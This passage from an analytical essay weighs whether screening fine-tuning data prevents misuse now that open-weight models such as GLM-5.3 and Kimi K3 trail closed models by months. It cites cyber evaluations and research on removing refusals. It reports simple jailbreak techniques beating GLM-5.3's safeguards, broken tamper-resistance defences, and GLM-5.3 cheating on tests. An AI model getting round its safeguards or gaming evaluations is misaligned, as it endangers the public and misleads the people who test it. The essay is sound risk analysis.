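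The backward-looking figure is more useful for judging what a customer can do today after a provider turns them away, and the forward-looking one for estimating how long a company can keep an ability from becoming widely available. Secret models don't affect the customer's options, because the customer can't fine-tune those either.

### Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and the government tests

Government evaluators have concentrated on hacking, where open-weight models have improved greatly since OpenAI's test. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute compared two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. It tested them on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks, including one that would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. The Chinese models trailed the closed ones by four to seven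 months, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI found it comparable to a closed model from December 2025 in general ability and to one from February 2026 in hacking, which implies lags of about six and four months. For DeepSeek V4, CAISI estimated a lag of eight months, much longer than Epoch AI's average (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). Different tests and Epoch AI's lenient rule for when a model has caught up could explain much of the difference.

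Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and was the largest open-weight model when it appeared. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the model's ten attempts at the 20-hour network, which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over. Kimi K3's average attempt got as far as step 17, which beat GLM-5.2 (step 11) but fell well short of the best American models (28.5). One of its ten attempts took over the whole network. The network had no active defenders, so this doesn't show that Kimi K3 could break into a well-protected company. But only a year earlier, every model in OpenAI's test had failed in simulated networks, though those networks were different.

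Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. The institutes tried it on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious result, whereas the leading American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. The American models had their outer safeguards switched off for the test. Kimi K3's safeguards were on but didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

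GLM-5.3 followed in August. Z.ai at first gave access only to selected security partners, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. It published the weights two weeks after the launch. In Z.ai's own tests, the model found known flaws more often than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was worse than both at writing exploits.

Outside testers confirmed that GLM-5.3 was a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security company Irregular saw it succeed in multistage attacks but also found that it broke instructions, according to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Cheating can make a test score overstate a model's skill, so testers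 need to check how the model reached its answers.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from the comparison, but the British and American institutes had found Kimi K3's safeguards similarly ineffective.

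Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* is less alarming overall. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability in October 2026, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The table lists the estimates.

| Source | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months (6 under the stricter rule) |
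| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 | General | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 | General | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The rows describe different models and tests, so the table doesn't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking. None of the estimates is longer than eight months.

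### What screening GPT-4.1 prevented

When OpenAI began to close its fine-tuning service in May 2026, its newest model for supervised fine-tuning was GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lag closed models by four months, so those available that May would have matched closed models from about January 2026, some nine months newer than GPT-4.1. Even with an eight-month lag, they would have matched closed models from late September 2025, five months after GPT-4.1 came out.

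Epoch AI's scores allow a direct comparison.

| Model | Who could fine-tune it in May 2026 | Score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Customers of OpenAI and Microsoft | 137.6 | 135.1–142.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Anyone with the equipment | 140.8 | 135.3–148.0 |
| o4-mini (reinforcement only) | Customers of OpenAI and Microsoft | 146.9 | 143.7–153.6 |
| GPT-5 (reinforcement only) | Customers chosen by Microsoft | 150.0 | 146.4–157.6 |
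| Kimi K2.6 | Anyone with the equipment | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | No self-serve customer | 158.2 | 155.4–165.8 |

Kimi K2.6 was 14 points ahead of GPT-4.1, nearly twice the gap between open-weight and leading models. It was only slightly ahead of GPT-5, and their ranges overlap, so the two may be about equally capable. GPT-4.1 had not held its lead for long. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek R1, released six weeks after GPT-4.1, scored 142.2.

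A data screen that stopped someone from fine-tuning GPT-4.1 for harm in May 2026 therefore didn't deny that person any general ability. They could lose access to a convenient service, and perhaps to a particular skill at which GPT-4.1 was unusually good. The screen also kept OpenAI from taking part in the harm, which a company may reasonably care about even if the customer goes elsewhere.

### The displacement argument

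These figures support the argument that screening mostly displaces misuse. Suppose that a provider turns away $n$ hostile customers, each of whom would have done harm $h$ with the provider's model. If a share $s$ of them switch to an open-weight model and do harm $h'$ with it, screening prevents

$$n(h-s\,h')$$

If both models are equally useful to them, and eight out of ten customers switch, screening prevents only a fifth of the harm. If the open-weight model makes each of the eight 25% more harmful, it prevents none. (These numbers are invented. No provider has published what happens to the customers it rejects.)

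The formula probably overstates how easily hostile customers would switch to the stronger open-weight model. They could have used it from the start, and those who chose a paid service presumably had a reason, such as a lack of equipment or skill. They may be less likely to switch than other attackers. The argument also assumes that the provider's only purpose is to stop hostile customers.

Delaying wide access to an ability gives defenders months to prepare. Fasano and colleagues say the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had comparable models. That is good evidence for delaying access to a frontier model, but Anthropic gained the time by restricting who could use Mythos Preview at all. Screening fine-tuning data for GPT-4.1 gives defenders no such time, because open-weight models have already overtaken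 GPT-4.1.

Finding a flaw early also helps only if users install the fix in time. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet delivered to users into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Attackers with an open-weight model can therefore use published fixes to attack users who don't have them yet.

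Some people think open-weight models help defenders enough to make up for this. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. A critic, Papadatos, replies that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change its tactics in a week.

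Fine-tuning through a service is easier than fine-tuning an open-weight model, because the customer doesn't have to rent processors or set up the training. That convenience matters to someone with little expertise, but less than it used to. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models, so an attacker who only wants fewer refusals can skip the training. With Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3, the attacker may not need an altered version.

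Kimi K3's weights need 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each, so most people would have to pay someone else to run it, as with Inkling. But the price is low. UK AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models they matched.

A fine-tuning service could matter more to someone who wants to add a dangerous skill, which takes more work than removing refusals. Yet OpenAI's experts, with a large budget, barely improved gpt-oss at hacking. They had more success in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. This is only one model from 2025, but it suggests that fine-tuning mainly gives a hostile customer a compliant model, which is easy to get elsewhere.

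A provider can give investigators account details, payment records and the training data. No provider has these if someone trains a model on a home computer. Anthropic used such records to trace the companies copying Claude. But the ShinyHunters affiliates used a stolen key, so the account led to one of their victims.

This reply is also hard to reconcile with strict screening. A rejected customer leaves a record of one suspicious file and then moves to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. A provider that hosts the fine-tuned model could instead accept a doubtful job, monitor it closely and switch the model off at the first sign of misuse. That would be reckless with a frontier model but might be sensible with one weaker than the open-weight alternatives.

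A hospital that unknowingly weakens a model's refusals through fine-tuning does not intend to misuse the model, so the availability of open-weight models such as Kimi K2.6 is irrelevant. The hospital needs someone to test the fine-tuned model and report any damage, because nobody can yet predict that damage from the training data.

This is probably the strongest reply, but it supports testing finished models more than vetting customers or screening data. A strict screen can even make things worse by rejecting honest customers. If the hospital gives up on the service and trains an open-weight model itself, it loses the provider's test and monitoring.

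The case for screening would be much stronger if customers could fine-tune the best current models. In the British and American tests of July 2026, the leading closed models took full control in about half of the V8 tasks, while Kimi K3, an open-weight model, did so in none. A customer who trained one of those closed models to stop refusing requests would have had an ability that no open-weight model then offered.

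On current estimates, that advantage would last well under a year before open-weight models caught up, or about a year if scaling01's forecast is right. A provider could therefore apply its strictest checks to a new model and relax those aimed at hostile customers once open-weight models had overtaken it. It would still need to test for accidental damage, which doesn't become less likely as a model ages.

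### Whether open-weight models can resist harmful training

Displacement would be less of a problem if developers could publish models that resist harmful fine-tuning, but ordinary refusals don't provide that resistance. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, reported that GLM-5.2 seemed harder to trick with clever prompts than other Chinese open-weight models. It added that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards however well it resists such prompts.

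Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the original training data, so that removing a model's refusals exposes less knowledge. OpenAI did some of this with gpt-oss, filtering out hazardous biological material and cutting several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but was trained on the full datasets. After removing both models' refusals, they found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the cut had no substantial effect.

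A more thorough filter has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on data without material relevant to biological threats. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such material, and their other abilities didn't suffer. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a model with a search tool might find the missing material itself. The experiment also doesn't show whether the method works on models a hundred times larger.

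Other researchers have tried to make a finished model resist later training. Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that their safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Later that year, Qi and colleagues, including several of the researchers behind the 2023 experiments, retested this method and a similar one. They found that small changes to the test could defeat the protection, so a defence that passes its developers' own tests may still fail against other people's attacks.

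Little had changed by mid-2026. UK AISI wrote that people with access to the weights can often easily reverse refusal training. It added that no current approach guarantees safety, though combining approaches could reduce the risk.

Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. A biological threat may depend on specific facts that a developer can leave out of the training data, but hacking depends heavily on general coding skill, which developers want their models to have. The gpt-oss model that failed at hacking did so mostly because of poor planning and persistence, which developers have strong commercial reasons to fix.

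Even a reliable method would protect only the models whose developers used it. An attacker can choose the most capable unprotected model and keep using a copy of GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 after safer models appear.
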